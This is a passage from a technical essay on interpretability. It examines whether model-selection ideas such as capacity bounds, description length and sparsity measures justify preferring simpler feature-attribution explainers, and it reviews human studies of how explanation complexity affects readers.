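That seems too strong for description length, since the bound Yang and colleagues state does link the length of a single rule to its error. But the bound holds for any language fixed before seeing the data, including a contrived one in which a very complicated rule has a one-bit name. The guarantee is good for whichever rules the language makes short, so someone still has to argue that the language suits the problem. Similarly, calling some quantity in an explainer "complexity" doesn't show that explainers with less of it explain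 new inputs better.

### Matching the terms

The analogy is easier to test with its parts side by side.

| Model selection | Choosing an explainer |
|---|---|
| Candidate predictors | Candidate explainers |
| Labelled examples | Inputs, and the model's outputs on altered versions of them |
| Accuracy | Faithfulness score |
| Noise in the labels | Usually none, because the model gives the same output each time |
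| Capacity of the class searched | The set of surrogates an explainer can fit, or the number of settings the practitioner tries |
| Error on new examples | Faithfulness score on inputs that nobody used to fit or tune the explainer |

Hill and colleagues use a different measure in the capacity row: how much the explanations vary across the dataset. This is a reasonable way to describe an explainer's output, but it isn't capacity in Vapnik's sense, which covers everything an algorithm could have returned and not just what one explainer did return.

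For the linear model used earlier, $F(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$, gradient saliency returns $(3, 1)$ for every input, while Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero returns $(3x_1, x_2)$, which changes with the input. Neither explainer fits anything to data, and both describe the model exactly. Saliency would also vary on a model with a curved output, even though its formula is the same. So an explainer whose output varies more hasn't necessarily had more opportunity to fit by luck, which is what Vapnik's correction penalizes.

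### Fresh inputs make most of the correction unnecessary

Vapnik's correction estimates how much worse a predictor will do on new examples than on its training examples. If a practitioner has scored two finished explainers on inputs that weren't used to build them, the scores already measure performance on new examples and need little correction. With 1,000 fresh inputs, two candidates, scores between 0 and 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula used above gives a correction of 4.3 points for each candidate. The correction is the same whatever their complexity, so it doesn't help choose between them.

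The correction does depend on the number of candidates. If a practitioner tries 50 noise levels for SmoothGrad and keeps the one with the best score, the correction rises to 5.9 points, because the best of 50 scores is more likely to be partly luck. The correction is still the same for a simple setting as for a complicated one. The remedy is to choose the setting on one group of inputs and compute the final score on another.

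AIC is even less useful for comparing explainers, because its penalty counts fitted parameters. Gradient saliency and Integrated Gradients apply a formula to the model, and nobody adjusts a parameter to improve their faithfulness scores, so both have a penalty of zero. SmoothGrad has a noise level that someone may tune, but that is one number for the whole dataset, whatever its size.

FastSHAP is different because it is itself a trained network, so like any other predictor, it could do better on its training inputs than on new ones. Comparing it with Integrated Gradients on those training inputs would give it an unfair advantage. The sensible correction is again to use new inputs, which makes it unnecessary to guess the size of the advantage from the network's complexity.

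The one-standard-error rule applies better to explainers because it already uses scores on held-out data. When those scores can't distinguish the candidates, the analyst may as well choose a simpler one for its benefits. Applying the rule to explainers requires specifying what those benefits are.

### The model has no label noise, but there is still uncertainty

Two loan applicants with identical records may have different outcomes because one loses a job and the other doesn't. A predictor adjusted to fit both outcomes is fitting noise. Most trained models, however, return the same output whenever they receive the same input. If the model's output has a strange bump near one applicant, that bump is part of the model's behavior. The model may have learned it from noise in its training data, but a faithful explanation should still reflect it. Smoothing it away could make the explanation less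 accurate about the model, even if it became more accurate about lending in general.

A person explaining a model can also generate more data by querying the model, whereas an analyst studying real borrowers can't quickly get the outcomes of another 10,000 loans. In *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) fitted logical rules to networks that had learned people's tastes in recipes. They treated each network as an oracle, sampling recipes and using its predicted preferences as labels, so they didn't need its training data.

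Simplicity can still matter when there is no noise. Fowlie (2026) points out in *It's all in your head* that the Bayesian version of Occam's razor needs uncertainty but not randomness. Someone who hasn't seen the output of a deterministic computer program can be uncertain about it. Similarly, a person who has queried a model at 100 points is uncertain about its behaviour between them.

Whether that uncertainty favours a simple account depends on the person's prior beliefs. Fowlie compares two laws for the height of a falling object, one quadratic and one with an extra cubic term. The cubic law can fit any data that the quadratic law fits. If the prior allows the extra coefficient to be large (a spread of 50 m/s³), four measurements favour the quadratic law by a factor of about 120, because the cubic law spread its probability over many outcomes that didn't happen. If the prior keeps the coefficient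 far below 1 m/s³, the two laws predict nearly the same thing and the data hardly favour either.

For an explainer, the equivalent belief would be about the model, for example that its output changes smoothly between nearby inputs. This is a decent reason to prefer a simple surrogate when the belief has some support and queries take a lot of time or money. When they don't, it is better to test the belief by querying the model at more points.

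### Surrogates can overfit

The original argument from model selection applies most directly to explainers such as LIME, which fit a surrogate to a sample of the model's outputs. LIME chooses the surrogate by minimizing a loss plus a complexity penalty:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(F, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $G$ is the set of allowed surrogates, such as linear functions. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the surrogate's squared error on the perturbed inputs, where $\pi_x$ weights each input by its closeness to $x$. The penalty $\Omega(g)$ measures the surrogate's complexity, for instance by the number of features it uses. In practice, the user usually sets a maximum number of features.

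LIME penalizes complexity so that people can read the explanation, although its objective resembles Vapnik's sum of training error and a capacity term. The penalty may also reduce overfitting. A linear surrogate with 20 coefficients can usually match 15 sampled outputs exactly and be wrong almost everywhere else. Limiting the surrogate to three features would help, as would drawing 5,000 samples, but only the feature limit restricts what the explanation can express. KernelSHAP has a similar weakness because it fits a weighted regression to sampled feature subsets.

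Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, worked out when this kind of overfitting is a serious risk. LIME draws a new sample for each input it explains, so a user can reduce the error by drawing more. Two other explainers, MAPLE and RL-LIM, use one fixed sample of real data for every explanation and give more weight to examples near the input. If the neighbourhood is narrow, only a handful of examples may have much influence on the surrogate.

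To measure the error, Li and colleagues take a real input, use the surrogates built for neighbouring points to predict the model's output there, and average the squared errors. They prove that, with high probability,

$$\text{error on new inputs} \le \text{error on the sample} + O(\rho\,\hat{R}\,\ln m)$$

For a sample of $m$ examples, the capacity $\hat{R}$ of the class of surrogates typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. The factor $\rho$ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap, from 1 if they all coincide to $\sqrt{m}$ if they are completely separate. With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants and the logarithm, $\rho\hat{R}$ ranges from about 0.01 with full overlap to about 1 with none, where the bound is too loose to be useful.

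This is the closest thing to a theorem supporting Hill and colleagues' rule. Wider neighbourhoods overlap more and tend to make the surrogates more alike, until the explainer returns roughly the same linear function everywhere. Explanations that vary less can therefore have a stronger guarantee on new inputs in this setting. Li and colleagues tested this prediction on neural networks trained on several regression datasets. The gap between the sample and new inputs shrank in most cases as the neighbourhoods widened.

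The error on the sample rose steadily with neighbourhood width, because one linear function had to cover more of the model's behaviour. Widening reduced the error on new inputs over some ranges, but making the explanations as similar as possible was not generally the best choice. For images, neighbourhoods of a practical size may hardly overlap, which makes the bound trivial. The bound also requires that the examples used to fit the surrogates weren't used to train the model.

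A practitioner choosing between two widths can measure the error on held-out inputs. If the widths tie there, the theorem gives no further reason to choose the wider one. Li and colleagues also prove that a model which is easy to approximate locally has a better guarantee on its own predictions. That may be a reason to choose a model, but it doesn't help someone choose an explainer for a model they already have.

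### More features did not mean more overfitting

In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) provide evidence on how large the problem is in practice. They trained a neural network on each of 16 tabular datasets and explained ten predictions from each. Each explanation was a linear function with a limited number of non-zero weights, and it had to reproduce the model's output exactly at the input being explained. They computed these explanations with both an exact solver and a faster approximate method.

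They first compared each surrogate's error on the sample used to fit it with its error on a new sample. With 5,000 perturbed inputs and a limit of five weights, the two average errors never differed by more than 0.005 on any dataset, both for their two methods and for LIME. The datasets had 12 to 1,652 features after conversion to yes-or-no form, and the gap didn't grow noticeably with the number of features.

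They then varied the limit from one weight to eight on four of the datasets and measured relevance error, which is how much the model's output changes across nearby inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. For their own two methods, relevance error fell steadily on all four datasets as the limit rose. If overfitting had been the main problem, the extra weights should eventually have increased the error. They didn't with eight weights or fewer and 5,000 samples, so the case for a shorter explanation in this setting has to come from the reader's needs.

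The result depends on a large enough sample. When Koriche and colleagues varied the number of samples from 100 to 100,000, the error dropped sharply at first and then levelled off, at about 1,000 samples on two datasets and 5,000 on the other two. Their worst-case guarantee requires far more, about 2.9 million samples for 100 features, a limit of five weights and modest accuracy. Someone who chose a surrogate's complexity from the guarantee alone would simplify far more than these experiments suggest is necessary.

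LIME's results show a different kind of failure. It used exactly five weights, like the other two methods, and often had a lower average error across the neighbourhood, but its relevance error was higher than the exact solver's on 15 of the 16 datasets and equal on the other. On one dataset, LIME's relevance error was 0.405 and the exact solver's was 0.225. LIME doesn't have to match the model at the input being explained, and in this experiment it never matched it exactly. Drawing more samples barely helped. On all four datasets tested, LIME with 100,000 samples did worse than Koriche and colleagues' methods with 100. Limiting the number of features can't fix this either, because all three methods already had the same limit.

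### Why a threshold suits explanations better than a sum

Description length raises a different question, because it adds complexity and error together in bits. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply it to explanations of a network's internal parts. They begin with the usual sum:

$$\text{total length} = \text{length of the explanation} + \text{length of the corrections}$$

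The corrections are whatever someone would need, beyond the explanation, to recover the model's actual behaviour. In ordinary learning, it makes sense to trade one term against the other, because some of a rule's apparent errors may be noise that it shouldn't fit. Gauderis and colleagues note that there is no such noise when explaining a model, because the model is known exactly. They therefore drop the sum, set a minimum level of faithfulness and look for the least complex explanation that reaches it.

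The two approaches can disagree. Suppose one rule for making 1,000 yes-or-no predictions takes 40 bits to state and gets 10 predictions wrong, while another takes 120 bits and gets 2 wrong. Listing the predictions a rule gets wrong is enough to correct it. There are $\binom{1000}{10}$ ways to choose 10 predictions out of 1,000, so identifying the first rule's errors takes about 78 bits. Identifying the second rule's 2 errors takes about 19 bits.

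| Rule | Errors | Bits for the errors | Total bits | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 10 | 78 | 118 | 99.0% |
| 120 bits | 2 | 19 | 139 | 99.8% |

The sum favours the 40-bit rule. If the user needs 99.5% agreement, only the 120-bit rule is good enough. If 99% is enough, both rules qualify and the 40-bit rule wins because it is shorter. (Stating the number of errors would take a few more bits, but the same number for each rule if the code has a fixed length.)

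The sum has another problem when the model is available to query. Suppose the practitioner doubles the number of predictions to 2,000 and both rules keep the same error rates. The 40-bit rule now has 20 errors and a total of about 198 bits, while the 120-bit rule has 4 errors and a total of about 159. The preference under the sum has switched to the 120-bit rule, although neither rule's accuracy has changed, whereas the threshold gives the same answer at both sizes. The switch makes sense in ordinary learning, because more data can justify a more detailed rule. But someone explaining a model chooses how many queries to make, and that number shouldn't decide how many errors a reader has to accept.

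Hill and colleagues' rule, like the threshold approach, considers faithfulness first and complexity second, but it compares the explainers with each other instead of with a fixed threshold. Suppose two explanations agree with the model on 99.6% and 99.9% of predictions, and the margin for a tie is 0.1 percentage points. They aren't tied, so Hill and colleagues' rule selects the one with 99.9%. With a threshold of 99.5%, both are good enough, and Gauderis and colleagues would choose the simpler one. A threshold suits someone who knows how much faithfulness the task needs, while a margin is more useful when the score has no natural passing mark, as with inclusion AUC.

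### Length depends on the reader's language

A rule's length in bits depends on which terms the language already contains, so it is not an objective measure of simplicity. Suppose each symbol takes 10 bits. A loan officer has a single term for the debt-to-income ratio, so the rule "debt-to-income ratio above 40%" has three symbols and takes 30 bits. Someone who knows only the columns of the dataset has to write "debt divided by income, above 40%", which has five symbols and takes 50 bits. A rival rule, "previous default and not repaid", has four symbols and takes 40 bits for both readers. The ratio rule is therefore the simpler of the two only in the loan officer's language.

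Theorists often play down this problem because translating between languages adds only a fixed length to a description, which becomes negligible when the description is very long. In this example, defining the ratio once would add little to a manual of 500 rules, but for a single explanation of 30 or 40 bits, a difference of 20 bits decides the comparison. Yang and colleagues also show that changing to a more general language can change which rule is chosen, even when it alters the guarantee on similar inputs only by a constant factor. The two rules can agree on all the training data and disagree elsewhere.

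Gauderis and colleagues try to account for the reader separately by dividing the length of an explanation into two parts. The first describes the model's components and how they connect, and the second relates those components to concepts the reader understands. A program can minimize the first part automatically. But a shorter first part may use components that are harder to interpret, and then the explanation improves only if the first part shrinks by more bits than the second grows. They can guarantee this by choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to components that are easier to interpret, but someone has to know which components those are for the reader in question. A loan officer and a software engineer may need different codes for the same model.

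## Measuring how complex a single explanation is, and what readers gain from simplicity

Most explainers return a list of feature scores instead of a rule, and such a list has no natural length in bits. Researchers therefore measure an explanation's complexity by counting the large scores or checking how evenly the scores divide the total. Hill and colleagues' rule is instead based on how much explanations vary from one input to the next. But when people say a simple explanation is easier to use, they usually mean that the individual explanation is short, and experimenters have tested that claim on thousands of readers.

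### Counts, entropy and the Gini index

The most obvious way to measure an explanation's complexity is to count the features with a non-zero score. This count is not very informative for gradient-based explainers, because they give almost every feature at least a tiny score. Hurley and Rickard (2008), who compared fifteen measures in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, object that a plain count treats a tiny score the same as a large one. Counting only scores above a threshold excludes the tiny ones, but the result then depends heavily on the threshold. According to a catalogue of metrics by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, some researchers count at many thresholds and plot the results as a curve.

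Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) do without a threshold in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*. They convert each score $\phi_i$ into its share of the total, ignoring signs, and take the entropy of the shares:

$$p_i = \frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j |\phi_j|}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when one feature has all the weight. It is highest when every feature has the same weight, where it equals the logarithm of the number of features. With shares of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the first feature contributes 0.25 and each of the others 0.23, so the entropy is about 0.94. Four equal shares give $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy makes these numbers easier to interpret. The first explanation is about as spread out as one with 2.6 equally weighted features. Some papers use base-2 logarithms, which give 1.36 and 2 for these two explanations.

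The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality, runs in the other direction, so a higher value means a simpler explanation. With the $d$ shares sorted from smallest to largest, it is

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} p_{(k)}\,\frac{d-k+\tfrac12}{d}$$

*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) applies this index to feature attributions. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) uses it alongside entropy to evaluate explanations of hate-speech classifiers. The two measures often agree, but not always.

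| Shares | Features above 5% | Features above 20% | Entropy (lower is simpler) | Gini (higher is simpler) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 4 | 4 | 1.39 | 0 |
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 4 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| (0.79, 0.07, 0.07, 0.07) | 4 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The order of the last two rows depends on the measure. Two equal features are simpler than one dominant feature with three minor ones by entropy and by the 5% count, but more complex by the Gini index and by the 20% count. Someone who computes all four measures and reports only one can often choose which explainer wins, so it is best to fix the complexity measure in advance, along with the faithfulness metric and the reference input.

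A worse problem arises when the faithfulness score uses only the ranking of the features, as inclusion and exclusion AUC do. If a developer modifies an explainer to square every score, the ranking stays the same, so the modified explainer ties exactly with the original. But after normalization, (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) becomes roughly (0.94, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02), and the entropy falls from 0.94 to 0.28. An entropy tiebreaker would favor the modified explainer just for exaggerating the differences between scores. The three tied methods on the price-prediction model are a real case of this kind. A practitioner who uses entropy as the tiebreaker should also compare the explainers on a metric that uses the sizes of the scores, such as infidelity.

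Averaging the explanations from two tied explainers, instead of choosing one, can produce a more complex explanation. For example, $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ each have an entropy of 0, but their average, $(-0.5, 0.5)$, has the highest entropy possible for two features. Bhatt and colleagues, who give this example, propose two search procedures that combine explanations while keeping the entropy no higher than that of any candidate.

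Combining explanations can also hide a disagreement. Suppose one explainer scores income and bankruptcy as $(1, 0.5)$ and another as $(1, -0.5)$. Their average, $(1, 0)$, removes the feature they disagree about, which lowers the entropy from 0.64 to 0. If the candidates agree on the sign of every feature, a weighted average only evens out the features' shares, so its entropy can't be lower than that of the simplest candidate.

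### What counts as one feature

All of these measures depend on how someone has divided the input into features. Suppose an explainer spreads its weight evenly over 400 pixels that show a dog's head. The entropy is $\ln 400$, or 5.99. If the practitioner groups the same pixels into four patches of 100 and adds up the weights, it falls to 1.39, although the highlighted area is the same. In general,

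$$H_{\text{pixels}} = H_{\text{patches}} + \sum_g P_g H_g$$

where $P_g$ is the share of the weight in patch $g$ and $H_g$ is the entropy of the weights within it. Grouping removes the second term. An explainer that scores patches, as LIME usually does on images, will therefore tend to look simpler than one that scores pixels, and the comparison says little about the explainers themselves.

Splitting a feature has the opposite effect. Suppose the 0.7 in (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) belongs to annual income, and someone replaces that column with two half-yearly figures that get 0.35 each. Entropy rises from 0.94 to 1.43, more than the entropy of four equal features, though the reader has only one extra line to read.

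Another weakness of the Gini index here is that it also depends on features with no weight. Adding four unused columns to the dataset raises the Gini index of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) from 0.45 to 0.73 and leaves the entropy unchanged. Duplicating every feature instead leaves the Gini index at 0.45 but raises the entropy to 1.63. Hurley and Rickard consider the Gini index's behaviour correct in both cases, and recommend it as the only one of their fifteen measures that meets all six of their criteria. But they took most of those criteria from work on the distribution of wealth. Someone reading an explanation skips unused columns but has to read duplicates, so entropy seems a better guide to the reader's workload.

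Comparing entropy across datasets requires care because its maximum grows with the number of features, as *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) notes. A value of 1.39 is the highest possible with four features but low with a hundred.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) has a similar problem when comparing explanations that score single words with others that score pairs of words or phrases, because these produce lists of different lengths for the same text. It cuts all the lists to the same length before computing complexity. This makes the comparison fairer but can hide the scores below the cut. If the shares are recomputed within the shortened list, an explanation with 1,000 equal scores cut to five gets the same complexity as one that had only five equal scores.

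Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) recommend in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* that researchers evaluate the choice of features separately from the explainer. Their example is a decision tree that identifies which of 12 copyists wrote a passage of a medieval Bible. They used LIME to explain one prediction from the original ten features, then overwrote three randomly chosen features with a meaningless value and used LIME again. One of the three was the distance between columns, which the tree relies on. LIME then gave incorrect results, especially about which features counted for or against the copyist, yet the surrogate's fit ($R^2$) rose from 0.13 to 0.39. Anyone who regroups or simplifies the features should therefore repeat the faithfulness comparison on the original model rather than trust the surrogate's reported fit.

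### Counting only the features that are needed

Entropy and the Gini index use only the scores, so a wrong explanation can be as simple as a right one. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez's effective complexity also uses the model. It is the smallest number of top-ranked features that someone has to hold fixed to keep the prediction nearly unchanged while the other features vary:

$$k^* = \min\left\{k : \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(F(x),\, F(x_{\text{top }k}, X_{\text{rest}})\big)\right] < \epsilon\right\}$$

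Here $\ell$ measures the error in the prediction, $X_{\text{rest}}$ stands for random values of the remaining features, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance.

The model $F(x) = 7x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4$, where each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, outputs 10 at the input $(1,1,1,1)$. Letting a feature vary lowers this output by half the feature's weight on average. If an explainer ranks $x_1$ first, holding only $x_1$ fixed leaves an average error of 1.5, holding the top two features leaves 1, and holding the top three leaves 0.5. With a tolerance of 2, the explanation's effective complexity is 1, and with a tolerance of 0.7, it is 3. If another explainer ranks $x_1$ last, holding the top three features still leaves an average error of 3.5, so its explanation has an effective complexity of 4 with either tolerance.

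Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez tested the measure on a network that sorts news by topic. For one excerpt, saliency, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients each gave non-zero scores to 25 words, but their effective complexities were 17, 13 and 6. They then kept only that number of each method's top-scoring words and replaced the rest with random ones. The network predicted the same class for 77%, 75% and 76% of the altered texts. They take this as confirmation that Integrated Gradients gave the most general explanation, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had already chosen the number of words for each method to keep the error below the same tolerance. It does show that, for this excerpt, keeping the top six words from Integrated Gradients preserved the prediction about as often as keeping the top 17 from saliency.

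Effective complexity has two advantages for breaking a tie between explainers. It uses only the order of the feature scores, so squaring them doesn't change it, and it doesn't count features with negligible effects. But it also partly measures faithfulness, because it is very close to rationale sufficiency. Two explainers that differ in effective complexity may therefore never have been tied on that kind of faithfulness. For the document reviewer described earlier, the difference is a good reason to choose the explainer with the lower value, partly on grounds of faithfulness.

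### Finding the simplest faithful text

Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026) apply the same idea to written explanations in *Evolving Explanations*. The models are formulas that a program has fitted to data. One language model describes the formula in words, and another tries to reconstruct the formula from the description alone. A program then compares the two formulas' outputs at 200 inputs. The description passes if the largest difference is at most 2% of the standard deviation of the target variable. If it fails, the first language model writes a more detailed one.

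There are five levels of detail. Level 0 requires only the overall trend, level 1 names each term and its direction, level 2 adds relative sizes, level 3 adds curves and interactions, and level 4 requires a full term-by-term account. Across 250 runs on five datasets, 84% produced a passing description, and the median level was 1. The pass rate was 100% on a dataset where the fitted formula was always $x_1 x_2$, and 62% on one with more complicated formulas.

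The low median level is a little puzzling. A text that gave only terms and directions wouldn't determine the coefficients of a linear formula, but 80% of the runs on a diabetes dataset with such formulas passed, also with a median level of 1. Many of the texts probably contained more than the prompt had asked for, so the levels describe the instructions better than the texts. The second language model was also told how large its error had been after a failure and got another try, which may have helped some runs pass. On four of the five datasets, the required level varied more between repeated attempts at the same formula than between different formulas.

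The method is still useful for applying the threshold approach described earlier. But a language model that can reconstruct a formula from a paragraph is not a typical reader, and Mayrhuber and colleagues leave the question of whether people benefit from the level 1 explanations to future work.

### Shorter explanations save time

A formula based on size is useful only if size predicts how much effort an explanation takes to read. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested this in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They hand-wrote sets of rules that supposedly described how a system recommended meals or medicines to aliens. The alien setting kept participants from using what they already knew. Participants had to work out the system's recommendation, check a given recommendation, or decide whether changing one fact would change the result. Of 900 recruits, 367 passed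 the practice questions and entered the analysis.

Each extra line in the rule set added about 1.1 seconds to the time participants took to answer correctly, and each extra item in a line's conclusion added about 2 seconds. These effects were statistically clear in only one of the two settings. Each new concept, such as a combination of conditions that the rules referred to repeatedly, added about 6 seconds in both settings, as much as five or six extra lines. Repeating the same conditions in several lines had no clear effect. Participants' difficulty ratings followed much the same pattern as the times.

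None of the formulas above distinguishes a new concept from a familiar one. Grouping features under a term such as the debt-to-income ratio lowers the count, but it may slow down a reader who doesn't know the term. Participants were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a combination of conditions wherever it applied than when a separate line named and defined it. Lage and colleagues suggest that one long line may be quicker to follow than two short ones.

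### Shorter explanations don't reliably prevent mistakes

Lage and colleagues found no significant effect of any kind of complexity on accuracy, but this doesn't show that complexity is harmless. They had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people could take longer over a hard explanation and still get it right. In pilot studies, time pressure lowered accuracy considerably. A clerk with 20 seconds per case might therefore make more mistakes with the longer explanation, although the experiments didn't test this.

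There is some evidence that shorter explanations help people answer correctly. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites work by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which participants were most accurate with at most eight concepts per explanation. The largest group preferred fewer than 16, so the length people prefer may not be the one that makes them most accurate.

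*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the experiments closest to a real tie. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. Some saw a model with two features and others saw one with eight, with the coefficients either visible or hidden. The predictions were the same in every condition.

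People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they were no more likely to follow its advice when that would have improved their own estimates. In most of the experiments, people who could see the coefficients were also less likely to correct the model when it badly overpriced an unusual apartment, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms. This difference nearly disappeared when a note pointed out the unusual features, which suggests that the coefficients had distracted people from the apartment itself. The eight-feature model with visible coefficients had the worst results on several measures, though this finding comes from an unplanned analysis.

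So a simpler presentation helped people predict the model's output but didn't help them decide when to rely on it. Lage and colleagues' rules described the system completely, as did the visible coefficients in the apartment experiments, whereas an explanation that lists three features of a large neural network omits a great deal. The experiments therefore don't show whether people reason better with a short, partial explanation than with a longer one that omits less.

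### People prefer simple causes but often want more detail

Psychologists have found that people strongly prefer simple explanations in some settings. Pacer and Lombrozo report in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* that in an earlier experiment by Lombrozo, 96% of participants explained two symptoms with one disease instead of two. The preference weakened when participants had evidence that the two-disease explanation was more likely. Those who chose a simple but unlikely explanation also misremembered how often they had seen the disease.

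Their own four experiments show that people tend to prefer explanations with fewer unexplained causes, even if those explanations include more causes in total. Suppose a patient is tired and losing weight. Insomnia and loss of appetite might have arisen separately, or depression might have caused both. The depression explanation has three causes rather than two, but only the depression is itself unexplained. Entropy and feature counts would miss this difference because they don't represent how features are connected.

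In *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) asked 233 people to rate similar explanations on a 100-point scale. Simple ones scored about 36 points higher, both for how satisfying they were and for how likely they were to be true. About 27 points of that gap remained after accounting for participants' own estimates of how common the diseases were and how often they caused the symptoms. Breaking ties by simplicity is therefore risky, because readers may believe the shorter of two tied explanations more even though it is no more likely to be correct.

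Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) instead found that people preferred more complex explanations. In *Explainable agency*, 111 members of the public and five industry experts compared more and less detailed explanations of the same conclusions, which a reasoning system had drawn about weather and illegal activity at sea. The public rated the more detailed version significantly higher on all five satisfaction questions in 10 of 18 comparisons, using a lenient significance level of 0.1. They especially liked general rules that connected the facts to the conclusion, such as why certain conditions cause fog. But the version with every logical step was no more popular than one without the trivial steps, and people disliked being told the obvious, such as that 35 degrees is hotter than 25. The experts reacted similarly.

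These results conflict less than they first appear to, because participants in the disease experiments chose between rival accounts of what had happened, whereas Blom and colleagues' participants chose how much of one account to see. A feature attribution is closer to the second case, because the model's computation is fixed and the explanation shows more or less of it. The disease experiments are therefore weak evidence for showing fewer features. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) also gives little reason to favor simplicity. It studied explanations that tell people what to change to get a different outcome, and found that people's satisfaction depended mostly on whether the advice was feasible, trustworthy and complete, and hardly on its complexity.

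### A simpler explanation may not seem more appropriate

Sinha, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested the entropy measure in a workshop poster, *Simplicity is not as simple as you think*. They generated explanations from 24 language classifiers and showed three annotators pairs of explanations for the same film-review sentence. For each pair, the annotators chose which explanation was simpler, which emphasized the words they would have looked at themselves, and which made more sense.

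Pairs of annotators agreed closely about which explanations were simpler (0.84 to 0.92), but much less about which were more appropriate (0.21 to 0.35) or made more sense (0.23 to 0.32). Entropy correlated fairly well with their judgments of simplicity (−0.63), so a formula can approximate what people recognize as simple. But the correlation between being simpler and being more appropriate was just 0.29, so choosing the simpler explanation would often mean choosing one that a given reader finds less appropriate.

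A heading on Sinha and colleagues' poster states that simplicity tends to align with human rationales, the words people marked as their reasons for a label. But the poster's abstract, published as *Simplicity isn't as simple as you think*, states that simpler explanations "need not align with human rationales". The poster's numbers help explain the difference. Sinha and colleagues combined three people's markings in several ways and measured how strongly an explanation's entropy correlated with its distance from the combined markings. Under the strictest way, the average correlation was 0.70, compared with 0.10 after shuffling the markings. Under the most relaxed, it was 0.27, compared with 0.23 after shuffling, which indicates hardly any real alignment. The abstract's wording is safer because the result depends so much on how one combines the markings.

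The poster also reports that better-performing classifiers tended to have more complex explanations. On all four datasets, the best classifier's explanations had higher entropy than the worst one's, by 0.3 to 0.74 standard deviations. Sinha and colleagues advise against optimizing explanations for simplicity. That advice makes sense for someone choosing or training a model, since favoring simple explanations might leave them with a worse one, but it is less relevant to a tie between explainers, where the model stays the same. Still, if a good model uses many words, an explainer that highlights only two may be leaving out part of what the model does.

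### Speed is the best reason to break a tie

The explanation people like best may not be the one they read fastest or use most accurately. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), 30 participants liked plain-language explanations best and decision trees least. Decision trees also took the longest to read, but people made the fewest consecutive mistakes with them. The explanations differed in format as well as complexity, so this isn't direct evidence against simplicity, but it does show that satisfaction surveys can be misleading.

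The clearest reason to choose the simpler of two tied explanations is that it saves readers time. If someone reads 300 explanations a day and one explainer's are three lines shorter, Lage and colleagues' estimate implies a saving of about 17 minutes. The real figure will vary by job, but a practitioner can measure it in an afternoon. Readers also save time only if the explanation they see is shorter. Many dashboards show the top five features whatever the explainer returns, so a difference in entropy saves hardly any time there. It is better to measure the complexity of what appears on the screen.

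Better reader accuracy would be a stronger reason to choose the simpler explainer, but the practitioner has to establish it for the task in question. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) proposes a suitable test, in which people learn from a set of explanations and then predict the model's output on new inputs. They see no explanations while predicting, because some explanations give away the answer. If people predict better after learning from the simpler explainer, that justifies choosing it for tasks that require predicting the model. If the task is to catch the model's errors, the test should include inputs that the model gets wrong.

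Preference is the weakest of the three reasons. It may matter if people would otherwise ignore the explanations, but Blom and colleagues' participants often preferred the more detailed version, and people who do like a simple explanation may trust it too much. Some readers also gain little from brevity. Subhash and colleagues describe a scientist who studies a model of protein interactions to find new leads. The scientist can spend an hour discarding false leads from a long list, but can't investigate an interaction that the explanation left out.

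## Measuring how varied an explainer's output is across a dataset

Entropy and feature counts can't distinguish an explainer that highlights only income for every loan applicant from one that highlights a different single feature each time. Hill and colleagues' globalness measure is meant to do this. It should be 1 when every input gets the same explanation and 0 when the explanations are spread evenly over all possible explanations.

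### Why varied explanations count as complexity

Hill and colleagues treat explainers as approximations to the model, a view they take from *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022). Han and colleagues proved that eight common explainers, including LIME, KernelSHAP, saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, all fit a linear function to the model near the input. The explainers differ in which nearby points they use and how they measure the error of the fit.

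Suppose a model's output rises by 2 for each unit of $x$ up to 5, then falls by 1 per unit after that. An explainer that returns the local slope gives two different explanations, which together describe the whole model. An explainer that returns the same slope everywhere is a simpler approximation, but it must be wrong on at least one side of 5. Li and colleagues note that the complexity of such a piecewise approximation grows with both the number of pieces and the complexity of each piece. Globalness measures only how the pieces differ.

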